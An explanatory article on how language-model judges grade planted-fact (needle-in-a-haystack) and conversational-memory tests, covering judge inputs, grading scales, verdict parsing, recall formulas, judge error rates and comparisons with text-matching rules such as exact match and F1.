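# Using Language Models to Judge Whether a Planted Fact Appears in a Model's Output

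## What is a planted-fact test, and what does its judge decide?

A planted-fact test measures how well a language model can find a known piece of information in a long text. The tester hides a sentence, the needle, in a large body of unrelated writing, the haystack, then gives the haystack to the tested model and asks it a question that the needle answers. A second language model, the judge, reads the reply and decides whether the planted fact is in it. Testers usually repeat this many times, moving the needle and changing the length of the haystack, and publish a recall score, which measures how much of the planted material the tested model returned. The score depends on both models, and an error by the judge can look exactly like an error by the tested model.

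### The needle test of 2023

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. Context windows grew quickly in 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo accepted 128,000 tokens, about 300 pages of a book, up from 8,000 for the earlier GPT-4. It was less clear whether a model could use everything in so large a window. In July 2023, researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and Samaya AI had shown that models retrieve information well from the beginning and end of a document but tend to miss what is in the middle, as the news site The Decoder reported in *GPT-4 Turbo's best new feature doesn't work very well*.

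Greg Kamradt's *Needle In A Haystack* (2023) provides a simple test and the code to run it. The tester places a statement, the needle, at a chosen depth in a haystack of a chosen length, asks the model to retrieve it, and repeats this over many depths and lengths. Depth runs from 0% at the start of the text to 100% at the end. Kamradt used essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham as filler. The needle stated that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day. This statement is unrelated to the essays, so a model that returns it has almost certainly read it in the haystack.

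Kamradt ran the test on GPT-4 on 8 November 2023 and on Anthropic's Claude 2.1 on 21 November. The slides with the results, *LLM Context Length Testing*, show 15 depths at each of 15 lengths for GPT-4, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, and 35 depths at each of 35 lengths for Claude, up to 200,000 tokens. GPT-4's recall began to fall in long haystacks when the needle was between 10% and 50% of the way down, and Claude's fell steadily as the haystack grew. Another instance of GPT-4 graded the replies.

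### Why the answers need a grader

A tested model answers in free prose, so it may repeat the planted fact word for word, paraphrase it, include it in a longer explanation, or deny that the text contains it. A program that looks for matching words is bad at grading such varied answers. *Where to Look and What to Use* (2026), a paper on memory in long conversations, gives an example. The question was how many doctor's appointments the user had in March, and the reference answer was "2". The model replied that there were two doctors and named them both. This reply is right, but it scored 7.7 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap.

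People could easily grade such an answer, but they would struggle with the number of answers. In *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent*, Machlab and Battle (2024) tested nine models with three different needles and collected 31,275 answers. They considered human grading too slow and expensive, so they used GPT-4 Turbo instead.

### What the judge sees

The usual arrangement has a compact form, which Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, write as

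v = LLM(q, r, c)

Here q is the question, r is the reference (the correct answer, supplied by the tester), and c is the candidate answer from the tested model. The output v is the verdict, which can be a yes or no, a category, or a score. In a needle test, r is often the needle itself. Lee and colleagues add that in this setup the supplied reference defines what is correct and the judge should set aside its own knowledge, which is important for planted facts.

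The formula does not include the haystack. In *Needle in a Haystack (NIAH)*, the version of the test in the public evaluation collection Inspect Evals, the scoring step gives the judge only the question about the needle, the target answer and the actual answer, so the judge has much less text to process. A judge that had to search the haystack might also miss the needle, and its error would then distort the measurement of the tested model. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis also withholds the source in some of its tests. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the judge for GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents, receives the task, the answer and one criterion at a time, but never the PDF.

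The judge doesn't need the source text to decide whether the answer contains the planted fact, because it is given that fact. Without the source text, though, it can't trace anything else in the answer.

### Presence, correctness and quality

Even with the inputs fixed, a tester can ask the judge quite different questions. One is about presence, or whether the output states the planted fact. Another is whether the answer is correct, with nothing false in it. A third is whether the answer is good, meaning that a reader would find it clear and useful.

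Suppose a tested model replies, "The best thing is to sit in Dolores Park with a sandwich on a sunny day, as the mayor recommends." Neither the needle nor the haystack mentions a mayor. A judge of presence should accept this answer because it contains the whole planted statement. A judge of correctness should reject it or mark it down because the model made up the recommendation. A judge of quality could accept or reject it. The reply is short and helpful to a visitor, and how much the made-up recommendation counts against it depends on the grading prompt, meaning the instructions, scale and examples that the tester gives the judge.

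Machlab and Battle found a real answer of this type. Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, returned the Dolores Park advice in full but added that the reason for it was OS X, Apple's operating system. The needle had been inserted in the haystack just before a sentence in which Graham wrote that the reason, of course, was OS X, and the model had read the two together. The judge gave the answer 3 out of 5, the score for answers with "moderate relevance" that contain inaccuracies. That score is wrong if the judge is deciding whether the fact is present, but at least defensible if it is deciding whether the answer is correct. Even on correctness, a judge with access to the surrounding text might have been more lenient, since the answer matched what the text appeared to mean.

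An answer can also be good without containing the needle. Asked the same question, GPT-4 Turbo sometimes recommended the Golden Gate Bridge, Fisherman's Wharf and a ferry to Alcatraz. A judge of quality might give that answer high marks, but a judge of presence would fail it because it contains none of the planted fact.

A correct answer can mean one that agrees with the reference or one that agrees with the world, and these can differ in a planted-fact test because the tester can plant something untrue. One needle in the Inspect Evals version says that "Virtual Rocket Band" was the first band to play on the Moon. A tested model gave that answer, and the judge marked it down because no band has ever performed there. That reason is true, but the grade was wrong because the tester wanted to know what the text contained.

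A recall score requires a verdict on whether the planted fact is present. A tester who also cares about invented details needs a second verdict, because a single score would mix missing facts with invented ones. Grading prompts are often vague about which verdict the judge should give. Machlab and Battle, for example, asked the judge to evaluate the "quality" of the response, with accuracy as the criterion, and defined each score mainly by how closely the answer aligned with the reference, but they did not directly ask whether the fact was present.

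### Grading without a reference, and comparing two answers

Some language-model judges work without a reference, and results about them do not automatically apply to planted-fact tests. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same task and picks the better one. Artificial Analysis grades its GDPval-AA test of professional work this way and turns the preferences into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Pairwise comparison suits work with no single right result. It is of little use for detecting a planted fact, because both answers or neither may contain the fact, and the preference does not show which is the case.

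A judge can also grade a single answer without a reference, relying on its own knowledge and on how the answer reads. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example of how this can fail. A system retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then replied that the passages did not allow an estimate. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it found that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

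Kumar and colleagues also found that judges did better with the source on a benchmark that labels claims as supported or unsupported by a source. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it doesn't flag, where 0.5 is chance. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The cheapest judge with the source beat the most expensive without it.

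A reference can replace the source only sometimes. Kumar and colleagues found that a reference helped on questions with a single answer. On news summaries, where many different texts are acceptable, adding a reference summary to the article removed most of the benefit of giving the judge the article. A needle question normally has a single answer, so a reference should help. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that judges without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit, and finds that judges given only a reference are limited by what it leaves out. Such omissions should be a small problem in a needle test, provided the tester supplies the whole needle and not a shortened version.

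### Where testers use such judges in 2026

Long-context tests remain the most direct application. In *You don't need long context* (2026), Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues ran 125 needle cases, with haystacks of 16,000 to roughly 500,000 tokens, alongside harder tests that require reasoning over many documents. One of the harder tests is AA-LCR. Its judge receives the question, the official answer and the candidate answer, and may reply only "CORRECT" or "INCORRECT", according to Artificial Analysis' *Long Context Reasoning Benchmark(LCR)* (2025). In *Encoding Context into LLM Weights* (2026), a GPT-5.5 judge graded answers against a gold answer without information about which method had produced them.

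Memory systems for chat assistants face much the same problem, with months of conversation in place of the essays. The assistant should recall something the user mentioned many sessions earlier. LongMemEval, a common benchmark for this, has an official protocol that uses a language model as the judge. *From Retrieval to Reconstruction* (2026) follows that protocol but warns of judge bias. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) reports results on LoCoMo, another conversation benchmark, using Claude Opus 4.5 as the only judge, with the same judge prompt for every system compared.

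Question answering over document collections uses the same grading step, but without a planted fact. FRAMES, which Belcak and colleagues also ran, has 824 questions whose answers combine facts from two to fifteen Wikipedia articles. The tested model searches the collection and writes an answer, and a judge compares it with the reference answer.

### Two ways for a judge to be wrong

A yes-or-no judge can mark an absent fact as present, a false positive that raises the recall score, or mark a present fact as absent, a false negative that lowers it. To count these errors, somebody has to determine independently whether the fact is present in each answer, usually by having people read the same answers.

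*Beyond Case Law* (2026), on questions about statutes, compares a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers with those of human raters. The raters were deciding correctness, but the arithmetic for presence is identical. Per 1,000 answers, the results come to:

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 612 (true positives) | 9 (false positives) |
| **Judge: incorrect** | 108 (false negatives) | 271 (true negatives) |

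In a planted-fact test, a good answer is one that contains the fact. Sensitivity is the share of truly good answers that the judge accepts, here 612 / (612 + 108), or 85.0%. Specificity is the share of truly bad answers that the judge rejects, here 271 / (271 + 9), or 96.8%. Overall agreement was 88.3%, but that figure doesn't show that 108 of the 117 disagreements were good answers the judge rejected. The judge was stricter than the people and would fail an answer that was consistent with the facts but not specific enough.

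Other judges err in the opposite direction. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes one that checked answers against lists of required elements. The judge accepted 10.4% of the elements that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, which gives a specificity of 89.6% and a sensitivity of 99.9%. A tester who knew only that a judge "usually agrees with people" could not tell which of these two judges they were using.

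That second judge's errors also clustered, with five of the 130 question-specific lines on its checklists accounting for 25 of its 85 mistakes. Its reliability therefore depended heavily on which element it was looking for. This is a problem for the classic needle test, which plants the same sentence every time. A thousand verdicts on the Dolores Park needle show a lot about how a judge handles that fact, but perhaps rather little about how it would handle another.

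## How do graded answers become a recall score?

A published recall score is an average of hundreds or thousands of verdicts. For each answer, the tester's program fills in a grading prompt, sends it to the judge, extracts the verdict from the reply and files it under the needle's depth and the haystack's length. The choice of grading scale and averaging method can change the score by ten percentage points or more, even with the same answers and the same judge.

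### The grading scale

The grading prompt has gaps for the question, the reference and the answer, along with a rubric that defines the possible grades. Kamradt's rubric, which Inspect Evals reproduces in full, has five grades: 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10. Machlab and Battle used the same definitions but numbered them from 1 to 5. Dividing by the top grade turns either score into a percentage, and the renumbering changes how much credit an imperfect answer gets:

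| Definition of the grade | Score out of 10 | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Completely unrelated to the reference | 1 (10%) | 1 (20%) |
| Minor relevance, but does not align with the reference | 3 (30%) | 2 (40%) |
| Moderate relevance, but contains inaccuracies | 5 (50%) | 3 (60%) |
| Aligns with the reference, with minor omissions | 7 (70%) | 4 (80%) |
| Completely accurate and perfectly aligned | 10 (100%) | 5 (100%) |

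An answer can earn most of the credit on these scales without containing the planted fact. *Scoring Evaluator*, a guide to grading with the software library LangChain, has an example with an almost identical rubric. The reference answer is that the socks are in the third drawer of the dresser. GPT-4, as the judge, gave 10 to an answer that named the drawer, 7 to one that mentioned only the dresser, and 1 to one that put the socks in the dog's bed. If the planted fact is the drawer, the second answer omits it but still gets 70% of the credit.

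The dog's bed could also have earned a 3, because it at least answers the right question. *U-NIAH* (Xiong, Gao and colleagues, 2025) kept Kamradt's five numbers but extended the lowest grade to "totally wrong" answers, which removes some of this ambiguity.

### Extracting the verdict

The judge replies in text, so a program has to extract the score. Machlab and Battle graded with LangChain, whose code finds the first item in double square brackets and accepts it only if it is a whole number from 1 to 10. Anything else, including a 7 without brackets, produces an error. The code doesn't check the score against the rubric, so it accepts an 8 in double brackets even though neither scale in the table includes an 8.

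Machlab and Battle's prompt contains two contradictory instructions. The first, directly after the rubric, is to respond only with a numerical score. The second, further down, is to begin with a short explanation and then give the rating in double brackets. A judge that followed the first instruction literally would have written a bare number, which LangChain's code rejects. The contradiction probably arose because the testers supplied the rubric and LangChain supplied the template around it.

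An explanation takes more computation to generate, but it lets the tester check the grading. Owen Parsons, who contributed the needle test to Inspect Evals, found the wrongly graded answers about the band on the Moon by reading the judge's explanations. From the scores alone, those errors would have looked like failures of the tested model.

A program also has to parse the replies of judges that answer yes or no. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, limits the judge to a single word and forbids any explanation. *InfoMem* (2026) has the judge write a brief reason and then a 0 or 1 inside a marked field, so the tester gets an explanation and the program can still find the score. *SimpleMem* (2026) uses the labels CORRECT and WRONG, and its prompt warns the judge that including both words in its reply will break the evaluation. Labels can also cause errors when one contains the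 other, since a program that searched for "CORRECT" would find it inside "INCORRECT".

When the judge's reply can't be parsed, asking the judge again is fairly harmless. Dropping the answer changes the number of answers in the average, and counting it as a miss can lower the tested model's recall score because of the judge's formatting.

### Filling a cell of the heatmap

Each verdict belongs to one haystack length and one needle depth, and these combinations form the grid of the heatmap. If the tester runs a combination several times, its cell holds the average score. Xiong and colleagues write this as

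H_ij = E[ M(A, Â) | L_i, d_j ]

where A is the reference answer, Â is the tested model's answer, M is the judge's score, and L_i and d_j are the length and depth.

An average of two or three grades is easy to misread. Kamradt ran GPT-4 twice on the longer haystacks, and *LLM Context Length Testing* shows 20 cells with partial scores: eleven at 65%, six at 55%, two at 40% and one at 85%. If each cell averages two grades from the 1-3-5-7-10 scale, most of them can be taken apart. Only a 10 and a 3 average 6.5, and only a 10 and a 1 average 5.5. So in 17 of the 20 cells GPT-4 returned the needle perfectly once and missed it once, which is a recall of 50%. The 65% cells look better than the 55% cells only because the judge considered the failed answer slightly more relevant. (The slides also show several cells at 0%, which this scale can't produce, so Kamradt presumably recorded those failures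 in some other way.)

By default, the Inspect Evals version covers 15 lengths and 15 depths. For the published results, Parsons used a smaller grid of nine lengths and ten depths, with ten runs of Mistral's small model and five of its medium model. The heatmap can also show effects that come from the judge. Keeping the haystack from the judge required changing the standard scoring function, which would have passed on the whole original prompt.

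Each Mistral model graded its own answers, so the difference between their scores reflects both how well each model retrieved the fact and how strictly it graded. The medium model scored lower than the small one, which Parsons had not expected, and it also rejected correct answers as fictional more often.

The medium model did particularly badly when the needle came at the very end of the haystack. To see whether the judge was responsible, Parsons searched its explanations for the word "unrelated", which appeared in 10% to 20% of them at most depths but more often when the needle came last. The judge was not given the haystack, so the needle's position could affect its grades only through the answers. When the needle came last, the tested model often returned it correctly and then added a note, for example that the statement seemed unrelated to the rest of the text. At least some of the poor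 results at the end of the haystack therefore seem to have occurred because the judge gave lower grades to answers with these notes, even though the tested model had found the needle.

### Machlab and Battle's recall formula

Machlab and Battle published their needles, rubric, grading prompt and recall scores, so readers can trace the grades to the final figures. They tested eight models at 35 lengths and 35 depths, giving 1,225 answers per needle for each model. To save money, they tested a ninth model, GPT-4 Turbo, at only 25 lengths and 25 depths, giving 625 answers per needle. Across three needles, the nine models gave 31,275 answers.

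The first needle was Kamradt's advice about San Francisco. The second gave the same advice with invented names, so that the best thing to do in "Thornfield Hollow" was to eat a sandwich and sit in "Harmony Glen Nature Preserve". The third was a statement that a company called PistachioAI had received a patent before its Series A, an early round of investment. GPT-4 Turbo graded all the answers, including its own.

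For each model and needle, they added up the scores and divided by the highest possible total. With N answers and scores s₁ to s_N, that is

recall = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / 5N

The lowest score is 1, so a model that never finds the needle still collects N points out of 5N. Its recall is 20%. The scale effectively runs from 20% to 100%, and to stretch it back to the full range one subtracts the floor and divides by what is left:

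rescaled recall = (recall − 20) / 80

Here both figures are percentages. The correction makes little difference near the top of the scale and a large one near the bottom:

| Tested model | Needle | Published recall | Rescaled recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | PistachioAI | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Thornfield Hollow | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | San Francisco | 68.2% | 60.3% |
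| Mistral 7B v0.1 | San Francisco | 44.1% | 30.1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | PistachioAI | 43.6% | 29.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | Thornfield Hollow | 40.9% | 26.2% |

Rescaling changes the gaps between the models' scores but never their order, so a reader who only wants a ranking can ignore the floor. On the San Francisco needle, GPT-4 Turbo's published recall is about one and a half times that of Mistral 7B v0.1, an early open model. With the floor removed, GPT-4 Turbo's recall is twice Mistral's.

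Kamradt's scale has a lower floor, 10%, so the correction is (recall − 10) / 90. LangChain's option to "normalize" scores only divides them by a number the tester chooses. Dividing by 10 turns a 1 into 0.1, so the floor stays at 10%.

Grades can also be summarised as a win rate instead of an average, but a win rate can exaggerate the difference between two methods if ties count as wins. Xiong and colleagues compared models that read the whole text with models that received only passages found by a search system. They report that the search system won 82.58% of the time, counting ties as wins. Ties are likely on a scale with five grades, especially when both methods often get full marks. The mean scores were much closer than the win rate suggests, at 9.04 with search and 8.67 without.

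### From recall score to needles found

Even without the floor, the recall score is an average grade, not a count. The rescaled score equals the share of needles found if the judge gives a 5 to every answer that contains the needle and a 1 to every answer that doesn't. It can also equal that share by chance, when the extra credit for misses balances the credit withheld from answers that contain the needle.

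Parsons's results suggest that a judge may come close to the simple case, because nearly all the grades were at the top or bottom of the scale. But GPT-4 Turbo's result on the San Francisco needle can't have consisted only of 5s and 1s. Its 625 answers could earn at most 3,125 points, and a recall of 68.22% corresponds to 2,132. Every answer earns at least one point, so subtracting those 625 points leaves 1,507. Each 5 adds four points to the minimum, and 1,507 isn't divisible by four, so at least one answer got a grade between 1 and 5.

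GPT-4 Turbo's typical mistake on this needle was to recommend other attractions in San Francisco. A judge could give that a 1 for being completely unrelated to the reference, or a 2 for having minor relevance. Suppose that every answer containing the needle got a 5. If every miss got a 1, the published score would mean that GPT-4 Turbo found about 60% of the needles. If every miss got a 2, it would mean that GPT-4 Turbo found only 47%, since 294 answers with a 5 and 331 with a 2 add up to exactly the same 2,132 points.

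For a weaker model, the range is much wider. Mistral 7B v0.1's 40.9% on Thornfield Hollow could mean that it found 26% of the needles or, if every miss got a 2, only 19 out of 1,225 (less than 2%). The true figure probably lies between these extremes, but readers can't tell where from the recall score alone. A tester could resolve this by publishing how many answers received each grade.

### The OS X answer

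The opposite problem occurs when an answer contains the needle but gets a low grade. Llama 2 13B's answer about Dolores Park and OS X, for example, got 3 out of 5. The haystack was 1,922 tokens long, with the needle 11.3% of the way down. Machlab and Battle inserted needles only between sentences to keep the text natural, but this did not prevent the mix-up.

Machlab and Battle found the case by reading answers themselves, and they describe such anomalies as rare. The answer lost two of a possible 6,125 points, which lowered the recall score by only about 0.03 percentage points, and Llama 2 13B still scored 97.4% on this needle. The loss matters more on the heatmap, where each cell represents a single answer. A reader would see a weak spot at that length and depth and conclude that the model had trouble finding the needle there.

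The grade of 3 also doesn't show what went wrong. An answer that gives half the needle and adds nothing could be graded in the middle of the scale, and so could one that gives the whole needle with an invented reason. These answers should count very differently toward a recall score, and a grading prompt limited to the needle would have distinguished them.

### Grades or yes and no

A yes-or-no verdict removes the floor. *Mem++* (2026), a paper on long-term memory for AI agents, defines its score as

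score = (100 / N) × (number of answers the judge labels correct)

The recall score is the percentage of answers the judge accepts, so a model that finds nothing gets 0. To reduce random variation in the grading, *Mem++* has the judge grade each run three times and reports the mean.

In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) used this kind of verdict on a grid much like Kamradt's. They planted invented facts in Balzac's novels at ten lengths and ten depths, and gave four models quizzes of 30 questions. Including further tests with the facts scattered through the text, they collected 26,160 answers. GPT-5-mini compared each set of 30 answers with an answer key and returned 30 lines, each a 1 or a 0, with no partial credit. In one of the scattered tests, where most of the facts lay near the middle of the text, ChatGPT-5-mini got none of the ten directly stated facts right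 and scored 0%, whereas Machlab and Battle's formula would have given it at least 20%.

A binary verdict still needs a rule for what counts as a match. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili accept a paraphrase only if it doesn't add, remove or change information, so the OS X answer would get a 0. The prompt in *MemOnce* (2026), another paper on memory, tells the judge to say yes if the response contains the correct answer, so the OS X answer should get a yes. An answer that scores 3 out of 5 on the graded scale can therefore count as a complete success or failure, depending on the rule. The *MemOnce* wording is better for testing whether a fact is present.

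Partial answers are harder to grade with two labels. "Eat a sandwich in Dolores Park" leaves out the sunny day, and somebody has to decide whether that counts. *MemOnce* tells the judge to say no if the response contains only some of the required information. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) reports that judges limited to "correct" and "incorrect" could accept vague answers that partly overlapped with the reference. It added the labels "partially correct" and "insufficient" but counted only "correct" answers towards the score. This seems a sensible compromise for needle tests, because the score is still a count of correct answers and the tester can also see how many were incomplete.

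There are also arguments for keeping partial credit in the score. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) treats a pass-or-fail verdict as a hidden score compared with a cutoff, so an answer can improve or worsen without changing the verdict if it stays on the same side of the cutoff. Cole altered the hidden scores in 14 ways that pass-or-fail verdicts could not reveal, and a three-grade scale revealed all of them. Cole is concerned with judges whose verdicts serve as rewards for training a model, where it is useful to know that an answer nearly succeeded. Partial credit is less useful in a recall score, since a nearly retrieved fact is usually still missing.

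*AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on how AI agents use software tools, also recommends three levels (0, 0.5 and 1). When its researchers converted these to two levels, the new ranking of the judges had almost no relation to the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.03. But they counted every 0.5 as agreement with the correct verdict, which rewarded judges for being undecided. The result is a good reason to convert half marks carefully, but weaker evidence that they are needed.

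A tester who wants graded scores should probably use a short scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 and found that model judges agreed best with people on 0–5. All three scales start at zero, unlike Machlab and Battle's. According to LangChain's guide, scores can also be falsely precise, since an answer with an 8 may not be meaningfully better than one with a 7.

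In 2025 and 2026, judges that check an answer against a known fact usually give a yes or no. Most benchmarks of long-context reading and conversational memory work this way, and *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) keeps the old double brackets but allows only a 1 or a 0 inside them. Graded scales remain mainly in tests closely based on Kamradt's. *U-NIAH* and Inspect Evals use the original five scores, and in *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) GPT-4o scored answers about Dolores Park from 1 to 10. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), graded scales are also still the most common choice in rubric-based grading, but the field is moving towards yes-or-no checks because graded scales are subjective and hard to reproduce.

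## When is text matching enough, and when is a language model needed?

If the planted fact can be written in only one way, a few lines of code can check for it without a language model, using very little compute and giving the same result every time. Most facts in ordinary language can be worded in many ways, so the tester has to choose between a text-matching rule that misses correct answers and a language model judge that makes mistakes of its own.

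### How matching rules reach a verdict

Exact match is the strictest rule. According to *FAIR-RAG* (2025), an answer passes only if it equals one of the reference answers character for character. Testers often normalise both texts first, for example by converting them to lowercase and removing punctuation. Normalising doesn't help when the model replies in a full sentence, because the extra words still prevent a match.

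Substring matching checks only whether the reference appears somewhere in the answer. It is sometimes confused with exact match. For example, *DENIAHL* (Dai, Pechi and colleagues, 2024) reports "exact match accuracy" for a rule that checks whether the response contains the correct value.

Word-overlap measures ignore whether the whole string appears and count shared words. Precision is the share of the answer's words that match words in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that the answer matches. F1 combines them:

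F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ROUGE is a related family of measures, originally designed to score summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, much like F1. ROUGE-1 and F1 both produce a number between 0 and 1, so a tester who wants a yes or no also has to pick a cutoff.

Sequence similarity takes order into account. A common version, included with the programming language Python, finds blocks of text that occur in both strings in the same order and computes 2M / T, where M is the number of characters in those blocks and T is the total length of both strings. This works well for tests where the model must reproduce a long passage, and *InfoMem* uses a sequence match for one such test, OpenAI's MRCR. Sequence similarity works poorly for short facts. If the planted fact is the number 7418203 and the model returns 7418208, the wrong answer still scores 12/14, or 86%.

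F1 has a similar problem with ordinary sentences. Take "eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day" as the reference, and suppose a model replies, "Find a seat in Dolores Park when the sun is out and have a sandwich." After removing "a" and "the", the reference has 10 words and the answer has 12. They share five: "in", "Dolores", "Park", "and" and "sandwich". Precision is 5/12, recall is 5/10, and F1 is 0.45. Here is how the rules treat that reply and three others:

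| Answer | Has the fact? | Exact match | Substring | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best thing to do is eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day. | Yes | No | Yes | 0.80 |
| Find a seat in Dolores Park when the sun is out and have a sandwich. | Yes | No | No | 0.45 |
| Eat a sandwich and sit in Golden Gate Park on a sunny day. | No | No | No | 0.86 |
| The text does not tell visitors to eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day. | No | No | Yes | 0.77 |

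The answer with the wrong park gets the highest F1 because it copies almost everything else. Any cutoff low enough to accept the paraphrase would accept both wrong answers too.

### Needles designed for matching

Testers can rely on text matching if they plant something that can't be paraphrased. RULER, a widely used set of synthetic long-context tests, hides values such as random numbers under keys, and the model has to return the value for a given key. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) uses three versions, in which the model has to return the value for one key, the values for several keys, or all the values stored under one key. The paper reports success rates over 500 trials, which a program can compute by searching for the values in the output.

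Dai and colleagues used the same idea. One of their examples pairs the key 66b1b1c9 with the value d53e0cf5. There are more than four billion eight-character hexadecimal strings, so a model that returns the right one has almost certainly read it. Matching is less reliable for short values. In another example the correct value is 6, and a substring check for 6 would also accept 16 or 60.

However, a model's accuracy on random strings is a poor guide to how well it finds ordinary facts. Dai and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B was essentially perfect on Kamradt's needles but much less reliable on random identifiers, especially in the middle of the list. They suggest this is because natural sentences are closer to what the model saw in training. The model tended to miss random numbers in the middle of the text and random letters near the end. The haystacks also differed (essays in one test,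 lists of pairs in the other), so the needle may not explain the whole gap, but a tester who had seen only one result would still have misjudged the model's performance on the other.

A compromise is to plant an ordinary sentence in which the answer is a distinctive name, such as the Inspect Evals needle about "Virtual Rocket Band" playing on the Moon. A substring check ignores plausibility, so it would have accepted the answers that the Mistral judge rejected as fictional. The *LongMemEval* results for Hindsight, a memory system, include a similar case. The question was where the user had attended a cousin's wedding, and the judge accepted the answer because it included "Grand Ballroom", which a substring check could have found without a language model.

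### What matching gets wrong

Text matching can reverse a comparison between two models if one paraphrases more. Dai and colleagues had limited access to GPT-4, so they scored Kamradt's needles with ROUGE-1 instead of a judge. Llama 2 7B appeared to beat GPT-3.5. When they read the low-scoring answers, they found that GPT-3.5 had been right every time but had reworded the needle, while Llama had copied it. They acknowledge that ROUGE gives low scores to correct answers that use synonyms.

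Substring matching can also accept wrong answers, as the denial in the table shows. In another Hindsight example, a user had taken a camera on three trips and later said the number was now five. The system correctly answered five but also mentioned the earlier count. An answer that swapped the current and earlier counts would be wrong, but it would pass the same check because it contains the same numbers.

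Text matching is more likely to give credit wrongly when a model writes out its reasoning, because the model may mention the planted fact and then reject it. One solution is to check only the final answer. To compute training rewards, *InfoMem* requires the model to put its answer in a marked box. The program keeps the last 300 characters of the output, takes the contents of the last box, normalises them and compares them with the reference. This prevents a string in the reasoning from being rewarded, but a correct answer outside the box also gets zero.

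### What judges get wrong

A judge can handle the paraphrase, the denial and the outdated number, but it has to process every answer, and it may give the same answer different verdicts on different runs. Dai and colleagues object to this inconsistency and add that judges are unlikely to scale to longer contexts. The scaling objection is weak for the usual needle test, because the judge's input doesn't include the haystack.

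A judge's errors are also harder to find. When a substring check fails, anyone can see why and change the rule. A judge's mistake can look like a reasonable reading of the answer. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a question whose reference answer was "professional wrestler, actor, and hip hop musician". The judge accepted the model's answer, "hip hop artist", but the human rater did not. The judge's verdicts correlated with the human ones at only 0.35 on questions about jobs, compared with 0.90 on questions about numbers. Many of the job answers listed more or fewer occupations than the reference, so the judge had to decide how much was enough.

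A tester who replaces word overlap with a judge still has to decide how strict the judge should be. In *Amory*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) rejected overlap scores as too noisy and used a judge to evaluate their memory system. They then found the existing grading prompt too permissive and made it stricter.

### The pottery example

Gadzhiev and Kislov (2026), in *Synthius-Mem*, use two questions from the LoCoMo benchmark to argue that a memory system needs a judge. One is about what pets a woman named Melanie has. The reference answer is "Two cats and a dog", and their system answered that she has a dog, Luna, and two cats, Oliver and Bailey. This is correct, but after articles are removed, only four of the answer's 12 words match the reference, so its F1 is only 0.50. A substring check would also reject the answer because it lists the animals in a different order.

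The other example is much less convincing. The question was what setback Melanie faced in October 2023, and the reference answer was "She got hurt and had to take a break from pottery." The system answered that she had been in a serious car accident during a family road trip to the Grand Canyon. Gadzhiev and Kislov call this factually correct, on the grounds that both answers describe the same injury.

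LoCoMo's own answer key contradicts them. In *locomo preprocess*, a copy of the benchmark's questions, answers and conversations, Melanie got hurt in September 2023, whereas the road trip was on the weekend before 20 October. According to the key, her son had the accident. She mentions the pottery injury in a conversation on 13 October, before the trip, so she can't have been talking about the car accident. Even if the two events had been the same, the system's answer leaves out the break from pottery.

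The mistake is easy to make because the question asks about October, when Melanie talked about the injury, but the injury happened in September. The accident did happen in October, so it arguably fits the question's wording better than the reference does. A judge given only the question, the reference and the answer has no dates to compare, and "got hurt" fits a car accident well enough. If the judge accepted the answer, the recall score would count a fact the system hadn't returned.

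The answer's F1 score is 0.07, since the only word the two texts share, apart from "a", is "to". That low score is right only by luck, because a good paraphrase of the reference, "An injury forced me to stop making ceramics for a while", scores only 0.11.

Giving the judge the source text is a better solution. *EnronQA* (2025), which asks questions about emails, shows the judge the original email so that it can tell whether extra details in an answer are real or invented. One of the researchers checked 100 answers the judge had accepted and 100 it had rejected, and disagreed with the judge on two in each group. An email is short enough to include in full, but for a long haystack, the tester could supply only the passage around the needle.

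### Matching and judges on the same answers

Ho and colleagues compared text matching and language-model judges with human verdicts on 1,288 answers from eight models, using questions from four reading-comprehension datasets. The average correlation with the human verdicts was 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1 with a cutoff of 0.5. The three language-model judges reached 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85. Lowering the F1 cutoff to 0.3 raised its correlation only to 0.45, still below the weakest judge.

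This result probably overstates how much a needle test would gain from a judge. Exact match did badly partly because the models added words or symbols, such as a percentage sign after 93.5. None of the answers from Llama 3.1 70B in the human-rated sample matched the reference exactly. A substring check, which the comparison didn't include, would have accepted "93.5%" but would still have rejected an answer that began "Two field goals" when the reference was "2".

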